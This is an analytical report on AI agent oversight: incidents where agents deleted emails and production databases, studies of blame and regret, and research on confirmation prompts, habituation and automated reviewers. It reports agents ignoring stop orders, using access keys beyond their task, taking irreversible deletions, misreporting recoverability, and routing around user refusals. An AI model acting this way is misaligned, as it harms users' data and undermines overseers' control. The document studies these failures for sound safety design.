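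The agent started deleting messages in bulk. One of its commands was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue, who was following from her phone, asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm, told it not to do that at 6:01, and told it to stop at 6:02 and 6:03. It carried on until she ran to the computer it was working on and shut the agent down. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she could probably have recovered most of them.

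Yue wrote that she had run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb" and that nothing "humbles you" like the experience. When someone on X asked whether she had been testing the agent's limits or had made a rookie mistake, she answered "Rookie mistake tbh". She said weeks of success with the toy inbox had made her overconfident. She took the blame even though she had told the agent to wait and had deleted every instruction she could find that encouraged it to be proactive.

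Yan points out that a plain-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced limit. Yue's instruction could restrain the agent only while it remained in the text the model was reading. Afterwards, the agent apologised and told her it had saved a hard rule to get approval first.

### The database

*How I Dropped Our Production Database* (from the newsletter alexeyondata) describes how, later the same week, Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. He had asked Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he had it use the same setup as the course site, although Claude advised him to keep the two separate.

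The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud equipment based on a file listing what already exists. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the cloud as empty and began building everything again. He noticed, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the missing file from his old computer, and the agent put it into its working folder without his noticing. The file Terraform was using now described the real course site.

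The agent then proposed deleting everything on the list with a single command, which it said would be cleaner than removing the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it go ahead. The command deleted two and a half years of students' homework and projects, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored the database 24 hours after he lost it. He had to buy a support plan that added about 10% to his bill.

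Grigorev said in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he didn't panic at first because he expected to restore a backup. When he found that the backups were gone too, he was "very, let's say, displeased". While he waited, he had to consider that the older courses' data might be lost for good.

He wrote that the incident was his fault and told Rootly that he didn't think Claude was to blame. But he also said he wouldn't have made this mistake by hand, because he would have known what the command would do with that file in place. So he thought the agent had helped cause the loss, but held himself responsible for running the agent without permission checks and for not stopping it. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, but he doesn't want to give up using agents.

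### Owners who blamed the companies

Other owners have reacted differently. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane reports that the agent was doing a routine task on a test system when it ran into a problem with its login details. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete, in nine seconds, the storage volume that held both the database and its backups.

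Crane blamed Cursor, which makes the coding agent, and Railway, which hosted the data. He objected that Railway let a single request delete live data without confirmation, and that a key created for managing web addresses could authorize that request. He wrote that he was "appalled" by Railway's response, and he contacted lawyers. His customers had people arriving to collect cars and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full.

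Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, also blamed the company. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted his live database although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but according to Fortune (2025), he recovered it. Lemkin wrote that he would "never trust @Replit again", as quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and promised him a refund.

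The owners' different roles may explain some of the disagreement. Grigorev saw the destructive command and let it run, whereas Crane learned of the deletion afterwards. But Yue hadn't agreed to the deletion of her email either, and she still blamed herself, so agreement to the particular action can't be the whole explanation. She blamed herself for her earlier decision to trust the agent with her real inbox, which is the kind of self-blame that decision justification theory describes.

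Timing and money probably mattered too. Grigorev wrote his account after he had recovered everything. Crane wrote his about 30 hours after the deletion, while his customers were still suffering and he didn't know whether Railway could help. He also had a possible legal claim, which gave him good reason not to describe the loss as his own fault. For Yue and Grigorev, admitting a mistake may have been a way to show that they take their work seriously. The four cases became famous because they were dramatic, so we can't tell from them which reaction is more common.

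These cases suggest that distress depends on whether people believe they can undo the damage. Grigorev stayed calm while he thought he had a backup. Lemkin had a working backup, but the agent misinformed him about it. An agent that misreports what can be restored may therefore cause distress even when nothing is permanently lost.

### How outside observers divide the blame

Like Grigorev, Carro and Lagnado (2026) distinguish causing harm from deserving blame for it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, they asked people in the UK and US about scenarios in which someone hacks into bank accounts and the victims lose money. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI each caused the loss, and how much each was to blame.

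In the second of the five studies, about 160 people each read one of three versions of a story. In the first, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. In the second, the user only asks it to make money, and the AI decides to hack the accounts. In the third, the AI decides by itself that it wants money to gain influence, and then chooses to get it by hacking.

| | AI as a cause | User as a cause | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
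|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose both | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |
| Average of the three | 73.3 | 60.3 | 64.8 | 61.9 |

On average, participants considered the AI more of a cause than the user (73 compared with 60) but blamed the two about equally. Within each of the three versions, though, they divided the blame unequally. They blamed the user far more when the user had ordered the hacking, and the AI far more when the AI had chosen to hack.

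Almost all of the change in participants' ratings came when the AI chose the method. The ratings hardly changed further when it also chose the goal. In the third version, participants still gave the user a blame rating of about 49, although the user hadn't asked for money. Perhaps they thought that someone who starts an AI is partly responsible for whatever it does, or they may have been reluctant to give anyone involved a very low score.

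In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and the human carried it out. When the AI asked only for money and the human decided to hack the accounts, the human's blame rating was about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same decision. When the AI ordered the hacking itself, the human who obeyed still received about 87, compared with 47 for an AI that had obeyed a human. The researchers suggest that people see a human as freer than an AI to refuse an order.

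Participants also judged the user differently when other parties were involved. In the fourth study, the scenario included a developer who had skipped security tests before releasing the AI. When the AI had chosen to hack the accounts, participants now blamed the user significantly less, even though this user had left the AI unsupervised. Their ratings of the AI barely changed. In the fifth study, the scenario described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame rating was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was described as a single system.

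Participants blamed the users in these last two studies less, although neither user had been more careful than the one in the second study. Participants simply had more parties to blame. Because they rated each party separately, they could still have blamed all of them fully. But the researchers compared participants recruited for different studies, and those in the later studies were on average about eight years older, so differences between the groups may have contributed.

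These results come from strangers judging a crime, whereas most harm by agents is accidental and often falls on the users themselves. Still, Yue had asked for suggestions and the agent chose to delete, so if participants had judged her case the same way, they would have blamed the agent more than her. People may hold themselves to a stricter standard than observers would, or may know of mistakes they made that a short description leaves out.

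### The moral crumple zone

People who operate automated systems can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisations behind it.

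One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. Much of the public discussion focused on their errors. Elish drew attention to the automation, which had given pilots little practice at this kind of flying and then left them in control at the worst moment. Bainbridge had warned of the same problem in automated plants. Elish was concerned that people assign operators in such accidents more responsibility than their control justifies, though she didn't claim that operators make no mistakes.

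By that standard, Yue was at least partly in a moral crumple zone. She gave a clear instruction, the software dropped it without telling her, and her messages from the phone had no effect. She had so little control over the deletion that she doesn't obviously deserve most of the blame, even if she accepts it. Critics can fairly fault her for moving from a toy inbox to her real one, but the makers of a product that offers to clear people's inboxes could expect users to connect a large one.

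Grigorev is a weaker example because he had several real chances to prevent the loss. He had switched off the permission checks, ignored advice to keep the two sites apart and watched the command run. He was surprised that deleting the database also deleted its backups, and the design of the service is more to blame for that.

In Elish's cases, a person takes the blame for a system's failure. People can also avoid blame for their own decisions by blaming the system. Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, discussed Yue's inbox at an industry conference in March. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports her complaint that technology companies escape responsibility by saying that "the algorithm did it". She wants audits that trace what went wrong and who was responsible.

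The hacking experiments give only limited support to the idea of a moral crumple zone. Observers blamed the user more than the AI only when the user had ordered the crime. If they automatically blamed the nearest human, they would have done so in all three versions. However, the scenarios stated exactly who had decided what, which people often don't know after a real accident, and the company that built the agent usually has better records than the user.

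A user's approval could also change whom people blame. Suppose an agent proposes a dangerous command and the user clicks "Allow" without understanding it. The agent chose the method, but the user appears to have authorised it. If observers treat the click like an order, the user may receive most of the blame despite having had very little influence over the decision. None of the hacking scenarios included such a click.

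### Regret after choosing an AI or an expert

Observers' judgements matter partly because people anticipate them. Someone who relies on an AI at work may later have to explain that decision to a manager. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, tested how much people regret relying on an AI when the result is bad, and whether that regret depends on what their colleagues usually do.

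In an online experiment, 245 people in the UK imagined being new employees at a consulting firm who had to write a market analysis. They could get help from a senior analyst or from an AI tool such as ChatGPT. They read that either their manager or their colleagues usually chose one of these. Participants didn't make the choice themselves but read which one they had chosen. In every version, the client complained that the report lacked important insights. Participants then answered five questions about their regret, which the researchers averaged into a score from 1 to 5.

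The table combines the groups that had observed a manager with those that had observed colleagues, since this made no significant difference.

| | Others usually ask the analyst | Others usually use the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employee used the AI | 4.32 | 3.90 |
| Employee asked the analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |

Participants expressed more regret about using the AI than about asking the analyst, whether or not the AI was the firm's usual choice. The difference was 1.13 points when the AI was not the usual choice and 0.65 when it was. Departing from the usual choice increased regret mainly among those who had used the AI, and made almost no difference among those who had asked the analyst. Kornowicz and colleagues had expected departing from the usual choice to affect regret more than using the AI did, because Bogard and Shu had found this in earlier experiments with algorithms.

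Kornowicz and colleagues think blame-shifting partly explains why people regretted using the AI more than asking the analyst when the report was equally bad. An employee can say that the analyst gave poor advice, but people seem less willing to blame software, which leaves more of the blame with whoever chose it. In the open-ended answers, participants who had asked the analyst at a firm where others used the AI often blamed the analyst.

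That evidence is thin because the researchers didn't measure blame on a scale, and this theme was prominent in only one of the four situations in the table. When participants explained how they would justify themselves to the manager, some said they had overestimated the expert and others said they had overestimated the AI, so people sometimes use an AI's failings as an excuse.

A simpler explanation is that participants thought the analyst would have done better. One regretted using the AI because a senior analyst might have given more personal guidance from "someone who understands my exact job needs". The employee who used the AI can therefore imagine a better outcome with the analyst, while the one who asked the analyst may assume that the AI would have done just as badly. This would explain the higher regret without any difference in blame. If so, the gap could shrink as people come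 to expect better work from AI.

The experiment is about taking advice. The employee finished and submitted the report, and no version had the employee do all the work alone or hand the whole job to an agent, so the experiment can't show whether a loss hurts less when an agent makes the decision. A more direct test would compare investors who lose the same amount after choosing a fund themselves, approving an agent's choice, or letting the agent choose and buy. Researchers would also have to tell the investors how the other funds performed, because people who never find out have less to regret.

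### Regret in real conversations

Users sometimes return to a chatbot and say they regret what they did with its help. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic.

The researchers were studying what they call disempowerment, which occurs when an AI leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. The third kind, "action distortion", is the closest to delegating to an agent. For example, a user might have Claude write all their messages to a partner, then send them almost unchanged.

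To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations. One model removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A stronger model then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest, from none to severe. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user saying they couldn't believe they had listened to the AI. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's.

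The researchers found signs of actual action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600. Actual distortion of beliefs was more common, at 0.048%, and they found no cases involving value judgements. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it because the messages didn't sound like them. The model-written summaries include phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", but the model was told to illustrate what users said without quoting them exactly.

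The 0.018% figure is a share of all the conversations, most of which had nothing to do with sending messages written by an AI, so it doesn't measure how likely someone is to regret sending one. About 40% of the conversations were about software development. The potential for disempowerment was moderate or severe in less than 1% of those, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Sharma and colleagues consider the figure a lower bound because it misses anyone who regretted a message but never told Claude. However, a model could mistake an ordinary complaint for regret, which would make the figure too high.

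In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Many of these users may have had good reason to be pleased, since potential harm often never happens. But users who rate a conversation during or soon after it can't yet know its later effects, such as a partner's reply the next morning. If an agent's makers rely on such ratings, they could favour behaviour that some users will later regret.

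In all these cases, Claude gave advice or wrote drafts, and the users sent the messages and took the actions. Some users felt afterwards that a message hadn't come from them, even though they could read it before sending it. When an agent sends the message itself, the user loses that last chance to notice that it doesn't sound like them. The user may find it easier to say "it wasn't me", but the partner who receives the message will probably still hold the user responsible.

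## Do confirmation prompts stop unwanted actions?

A confirmation prompt can stop an unwanted action only if the user can recognize which requests to refuse. Many agents make this hard because the prompt for listing the files in a folder looks just like the prompt for erasing them.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and its user would want to refuse ten of them. If the agent asks before every action, the appearance of a prompt doesn't help the user spot the unwanted ones, because each action still has a 1% chance of being unwanted. The user can learn more only by reading the prompt's text, and for 990 of the 1,000 prompts the answer is still "Allow".

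### How people learn to ignore warnings

When people see or hear something repeatedly, they tend to respond to it less, which psychologists call habituation. In one common account, the brain forms a model of something when it first appears and compares what comes later with that model. When the two match, people pay less attention without deciding to. Researchers studied habituation to computer security warnings long before people used AI agents.

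Attention to repeated warnings can drop very quickly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that activity in the brain's visual areas fell sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 15 people over five days. Each day, the participants viewed 260 images in a scanner, most of them warnings, while an eye tracker counted how often their gaze settled on part of an image. The average fell from 9.1 times per image on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to cancel the decline.

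These people had nothing to lose by looking away, so the same researchers ran a three-week experiment with 102 students on their own phones. Every weekday, the students installed and ranked three apps from an online store, which listed the permissions each app required before the download. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that required permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had passed a quiz on this list.

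Study participants saw fewer than five permission warnings a day. At the start, they rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in design rejected 76%.

The students knew what to look for and could easily pick another app, so confusion and inconvenience don't explain the decline well. They may have become less careful because nothing terrible happened when they installed a risky app. But the students with changing warnings could have learned the same thing, and they remained more careful, which suggests that attention explains much of the difference between the groups.

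Habituation also spreads to messages that people have never seen before. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) found in an online experiment that people who had grown used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a one-time security warning and were less likely to obey it. The size of the effect depended on how similar the two messages looked, and the experiment ruled out fatigue as the cause. A user who has clicked through 50 harmless prompts could therefore overlook the first request to delete a database.

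### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August. It thinks the August figure suggests that many users are "clicking through reflexively". Both figures are the company's own data, and it benefits when its agents can work longer without interruption.

The approval rate alone can't show this. If nearly every request is safe, an attentive user will approve nearly every request, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. In the example above, a perfect user would approve 99% of requests. A user who approves 97% refuses 30 out of 1,000, and those 30 could include all ten bad actions or none. The rate may have risen from 93% to 97% because users became less careful or because the agent made fewer bad requests.

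Web browser users heed some security warnings but click through many others. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from over 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. The researchers say that either users were ignoring valid warnings or the browser was annoying them with invalid ones (quoted in WeLiveSecurity, *warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts*, 2013). Users continued past only a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malware and phishing, and a tenth of Firefox's.

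Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The gap between this and the 3% rejection rate for single commands doesn't measure inattention, because a plan contains more to disagree with, and someone who rejects a plan may only want a small change.

*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests, and they could choose more than one answer. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that agents lose their speed advantage when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

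Most respondents (76.6%) also said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If they do, skimming other requests does little harm. But a study would have to plant a dangerous request to test whether people notice it.

In the test with paid testers, Anthropic changed the text of one ordinary prompt in each session to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused it. This is much better evidence of failed oversight than the approval rate, because everyone should have refused.

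Fatigue during the session explains only part of this failure, because even fresh testers approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands. They may have already been in the habit of clicking "Allow" at work, not understood the command, or not cared what happened to a test system.

### Why Anthropic stopped asking by default

Auto mode, which Anthropic made its default in August, has a second AI model review the agent's actions. This reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the ordinary prompts return.

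Anthropic's main argument for the change is that auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed.

The company also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work.

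Anthropic wanted fewer interruptions as well as fewer accidents. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. In recent versions of Claude Code, terminal sessions start in auto mode by default on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users can still write rules that make Claude ask before using particular tools.

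These results show that automated review beats people who approve almost everything, but not that it beats someone who reads each request carefully. In March, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and Anthropic warned that it was not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Willison, a software developer, agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval, but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the August test and wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

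### Three ways to supervise a simulated day

To see how people who don't read commands at work, as software developers do, handle an agent's requests, Yan recruited 113 US adults who didn't work in the software industry. Each spent about 11 minutes supervising a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel to the airport and planning for the rest of a trip.

The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks it had been given, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond those tasks. Every prompt described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants worked under one of three designs:

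- **Per-action approval (34 people):** the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review (44 people):** a model let eight necessary actions go ahead and passed the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, it never blocked anything itself.
- **Standing rules (35 people):** before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

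| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Without oversight, the assistant would have carried out all seven overreach actions. Per-action approval stopped an average of 4.2 of them. The assistant still completed 94% of the necessary actions in that group, so participants weren't simply refusing everything.

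People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for the order and type of action, they blocked 20 percentage points less than the per-action group and 14.5 points less than the automated-review group. Only the difference from the per-action group remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time, though they might over many days.

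The rules blocked so little mainly because participants set most of them to "ask", which left the decision to a prompt. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for every rule. The assistant carried out 148 overreach actions in this group. Participants had approved 133 of them at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

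Participants in all three groups said they felt highly in control, and their ratings of control, effort and understanding didn't differ reliably between designs. So someone can write four rules, approve most of the overreach, and still feel as much in control as someone who refuses most of it.

### Why did people with rules approve more?

Fatigue is a poor explanation, because the per-action group saw the most prompts and refused the largest share of overreaching actions. The session was also too short for the kind of habituation Vance and colleagues observed over weeks.

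The 66.8% approval rate is high partly because of who saw the prompts. People who chose "never" for private data saw no prompt about reading private messages, so the rate leaves out those most likely to refuse. But the share of overreach blocked counts everyone, and the standing-rules group still blocked less than the per-action group. If people with "ask" rules had approved each action only as often as the per-action group did, the standing-rules group would have blocked about 61% of overreach, roughly matching the per-action group. The shortfall therefore comes from people with "ask" rules approving actions more often when prompted.

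Perhaps people who wrote rules felt already protected, or trusted an assistant that seemed to follow their instructions. Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons, so both ideas are guesses.

Participants' choice of "ask" is easier to understand, because a rule covers cases its author hasn't seen yet, and three of the four categories contained both necessary and overreach actions. A rule of "never spend money" would have blocked both the insurance nobody requested and the ride to the airport. Participants had judged two examples from each category before writing their rules, and when their two answers differed, they nearly always chose "ask".

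Broad categories are only part of the explanation. Participants who gave the same firm answer to both examples ("do it automatically" twice or "never" twice) turned it into a matching rule only half the time. Yan concludes that people may know what they prefer and still not want to commit to it in advance.

In 56 cases, the assistant asked to do something that the participant had earlier said it should never do. Participants approved 24 of these requests. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or agreed without thinking much about it.

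### Was the overreach unwanted?

Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't call for it, whether or not the participant would have liked it. The approval rates for the seven actions suggest that this definition matters.

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules, if prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
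| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Most people apparently found the phone call helpful. Someone who reads the offer of insurance and accepts it may simply want insurance, in which case the prompt worked as intended. How often people refused extras in the study is therefore only a rough guide to how often prompts stop actions that users don't want. The approvals that contradicted an earlier "never" are stronger evidence of a problem, but there were only 24.

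Saying yes was also easy because no real money left anyone's account and no stranger read anyone's post. People might refuse more often if the bank transactions were their own. But they would probably supervise a real assistant for months, which would give them time to become habituated to the prompts.

Assignment to groups was only partly random. After the first 100 submissions, Yan put all new participants in the standing-rules group to bring its size closer to the others. This change doesn't seem to have caused the result. Among the randomly assigned participants, the standing-rules group blocked 25 points less overreach than the per-action group, although only 16 people had written rules by then.

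### Rules that decide too little or too much

A rule protects users without requiring their attention only if it blocks an action outright instead of triggering a prompt. In Yan's study, "never" rules automatically blocked 31 overreach actions, but they also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

Such rules also depend on software recognising which actions they cover. Yan set the categories by hand for the experiment, but also tested a language model that assigns tools to categories from their descriptions. A "never" rule that relied on the model's categories would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. The model categorised some ambiguous tools differently from one run to the next.

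Claude Code's users often allow too much. In June 2026, 49.5% of people using its command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and that another 43% allowed the agent to run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Auto mode ignores these broad rules so that the commands still go to its reviewer.

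Software could help people write narrower rules. Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the agent could offer to message that colleague without asking, but continue to ask about new recipients. But *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that people also approve repeatedly because they are tired or have a deadline. A system that treats those approvals as preferences will turn a lapse of attention into a permanent permission, so the user should at least have to confirm the new rule.

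### What a prompt needs in order to carry information

Prompts are more informative when they appear mainly for actions that may be wrong. In Anthropic's March tests, an automated reviewer missed 17% of overreaching actions and flagged 0.4% of ordinary ones. If a reviewer with those error rates decided which actions needed a prompt in the earlier example, where ten of the agent's 1,000 actions are bad, the user would see about 12 prompts, eight of them for bad actions. About two bad actions would go ahead without a prompt.

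Prompting selectively isn't enough, though. In Yan's automated-review group, seven of the ten prompts concerned overreach, and the instructions had told participants that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. Participants still approved those seven actions 46% of the time.

A serious request should also look different from a routine one. A design reserved for serious requests can keep people's attention for longer and show them which requests are dangerous, while constantly changing the design, as Vance and colleagues did, only keeps their attention. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a follow-up to the earlier study of notifications, found that people's habituation to notifications carried over less to security warnings that looked different or required a different kind of response. For example, an agent might have the user type the amount before a large payment instead of clicking the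 usual button.

To stop unwanted actions, a confirmation prompt has to describe what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the program in that file does. These reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often prompts succeed.

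People who saw Yan's plain-language prompts refused about 60% of overreaching actions, while Anthropic's testers, who saw commands, refused 14% of dangerous ones. Clearer wording may explain some of the difference, but the people and the actions were also very different. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also state whether the user can undo the action and how.

Users also need to know what a refusal covers. One practitioner interviewed for that study refused several of a coding agent's requests, then found that it had stopped asking and continued the task another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals. A prompt could let users refuse either the specific command or any action with the same effect.

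Yan's prompts didn't say whether the user had asked for the action, and that information might have mattered a great deal. In the survey of practitioners, 67.3% said they were less likely to permit an action that didn't fit the task. People can forget what they asked for, especially after an hour, and they can easily mistake a useful extra for part of the task.

Software sometimes gets this wrong too. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, its automated reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might take a request to "clean up" proposed code changes as permission to overwrite their history.

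A prompt could therefore show the user's instruction alongside the proposed action and let the user compare them. For the cottage, it might read "Pay $580. You asked for a cottage for no more than $600." If the agent then tried to add insurance, the next prompt might read "Pay $12 for travel insurance. Your request did not mention insurance." Neither Yan nor Anthropic tested prompts like these.

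## When should an agent stop and ask?

Users become less attentive when an agent asks before every action, but an agent will sometimes buy the wrong thing if it never asks. Researchers were treating the choice between acting and asking as a calculation long before language models could make bookings.

### Act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email its user opened and estimated the chance that the user would want to schedule something. It then filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing. Horvitz's rule was to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes to the user, weighted by their probability.

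Some invented values, on a scale from 0 to 1, show how the rule works.

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the user wants an appointment, acting is worth p on average, asking is worth 0.8 + 0.1p, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6p. With these values, the program should do nothing when p is below 29%, ask when p is between 29% and 89%, and act when p is above 89%. Asking is the best option only when the program is unsure what the user wants.

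These thresholds depend on what the user is doing. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action bothers people more when they are absorbed in something else, so in that case the program should need more certainty before it acts. LookOut also waited longer before offering help with long messages, because people spent more time on them before they were ready to open the calendar.

Horvitz also recommended "doing less" when a program is unsure. If LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) likewise gives an agent four options: stay silent, ask, assist or act. An agent that is unsure about an email could write it and save it as a draft.

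### A threshold for asking

Someone who has given an agent a task usually wants it done, so the main choice is between acting and asking. Let e be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it is, and k the cost of interrupting the user. If the user's answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

e × L > k

Suppose a wrong booking would cost the traveller $100 and answering a question takes time worth $2. The agent should ask if it estimates the chance of a mistake at above 2%. The traveller makes a similar comparison when deciding whether to check a booking, but the agent can make it before spending any money.

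Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, prove a version of this rule for voice agents in which L is the harm a wrong action does plus the benefit the user would have had from the right one. In their example, the right action is worth 1 and asking a question subtracts 0.3. If a wrong action does 1 unit of harm, L is 2, and the agent should ask when the chance of error exceeds 15%. If a wrong action is irreversible and does 10 units of harm, L is 11, and the threshold falls to 2.7%. The same evidence can therefore be enough for an agent to read out the weather without asking, but not to place an order.

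Small doubts also add up. A voice agent must judge whether it heard the words correctly, whether the speaker is entitled to give the order, and whether the speaker was talking to it rather than to someone else in the room. If it is 95% sure of each and the three are independent, it is only about 86% sure of all of them. That is just enough for the reversible action in the example and far too little for the irreversible one.

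Latif and colleagues tested a separate decision step that weighed this kind of evidence before the agent acted. On recorded audio, it cut the share of overheard remarks that the agent treated as commands from 41% to between 7% and 10%. The agent still served 83 to 85% of valid requests, assuming that its questions to users succeeded.

Questions often fail, though. As in the traveller's own decision about checking, the share of mistakes that the user would catch, d, matters too, and asking is worthwhile when

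e × d × L > k

Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the traveller were that inattentive, the threshold for asking would rise from 2% to about 15%. A low d is better treated as a reason to write clearer prompts, or to block the action with a standing rule, than as permission for the agent to act more freely. People pay less attention as prompts multiply, so k should include the attention that each needless question takes from the next one.

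Being unsure isn't always a reason to ask. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent estimate how much an answer would improve its choice on average. Suppose an agent is booking a cottage for a traveller who has a 60% chance of wanting a sea view and a 40% chance of wanting a garden, and getting the right one is worth $50 to them. Booking the sea view now is worth $30 on average. Asking first is worth $48, which is $50 minus $2 for the interruption, so asking gains $18. The agent may be equally unsure whether the traveller eats breakfast, but if no cottage serves it, asking has no value because the answer can't change the booking.

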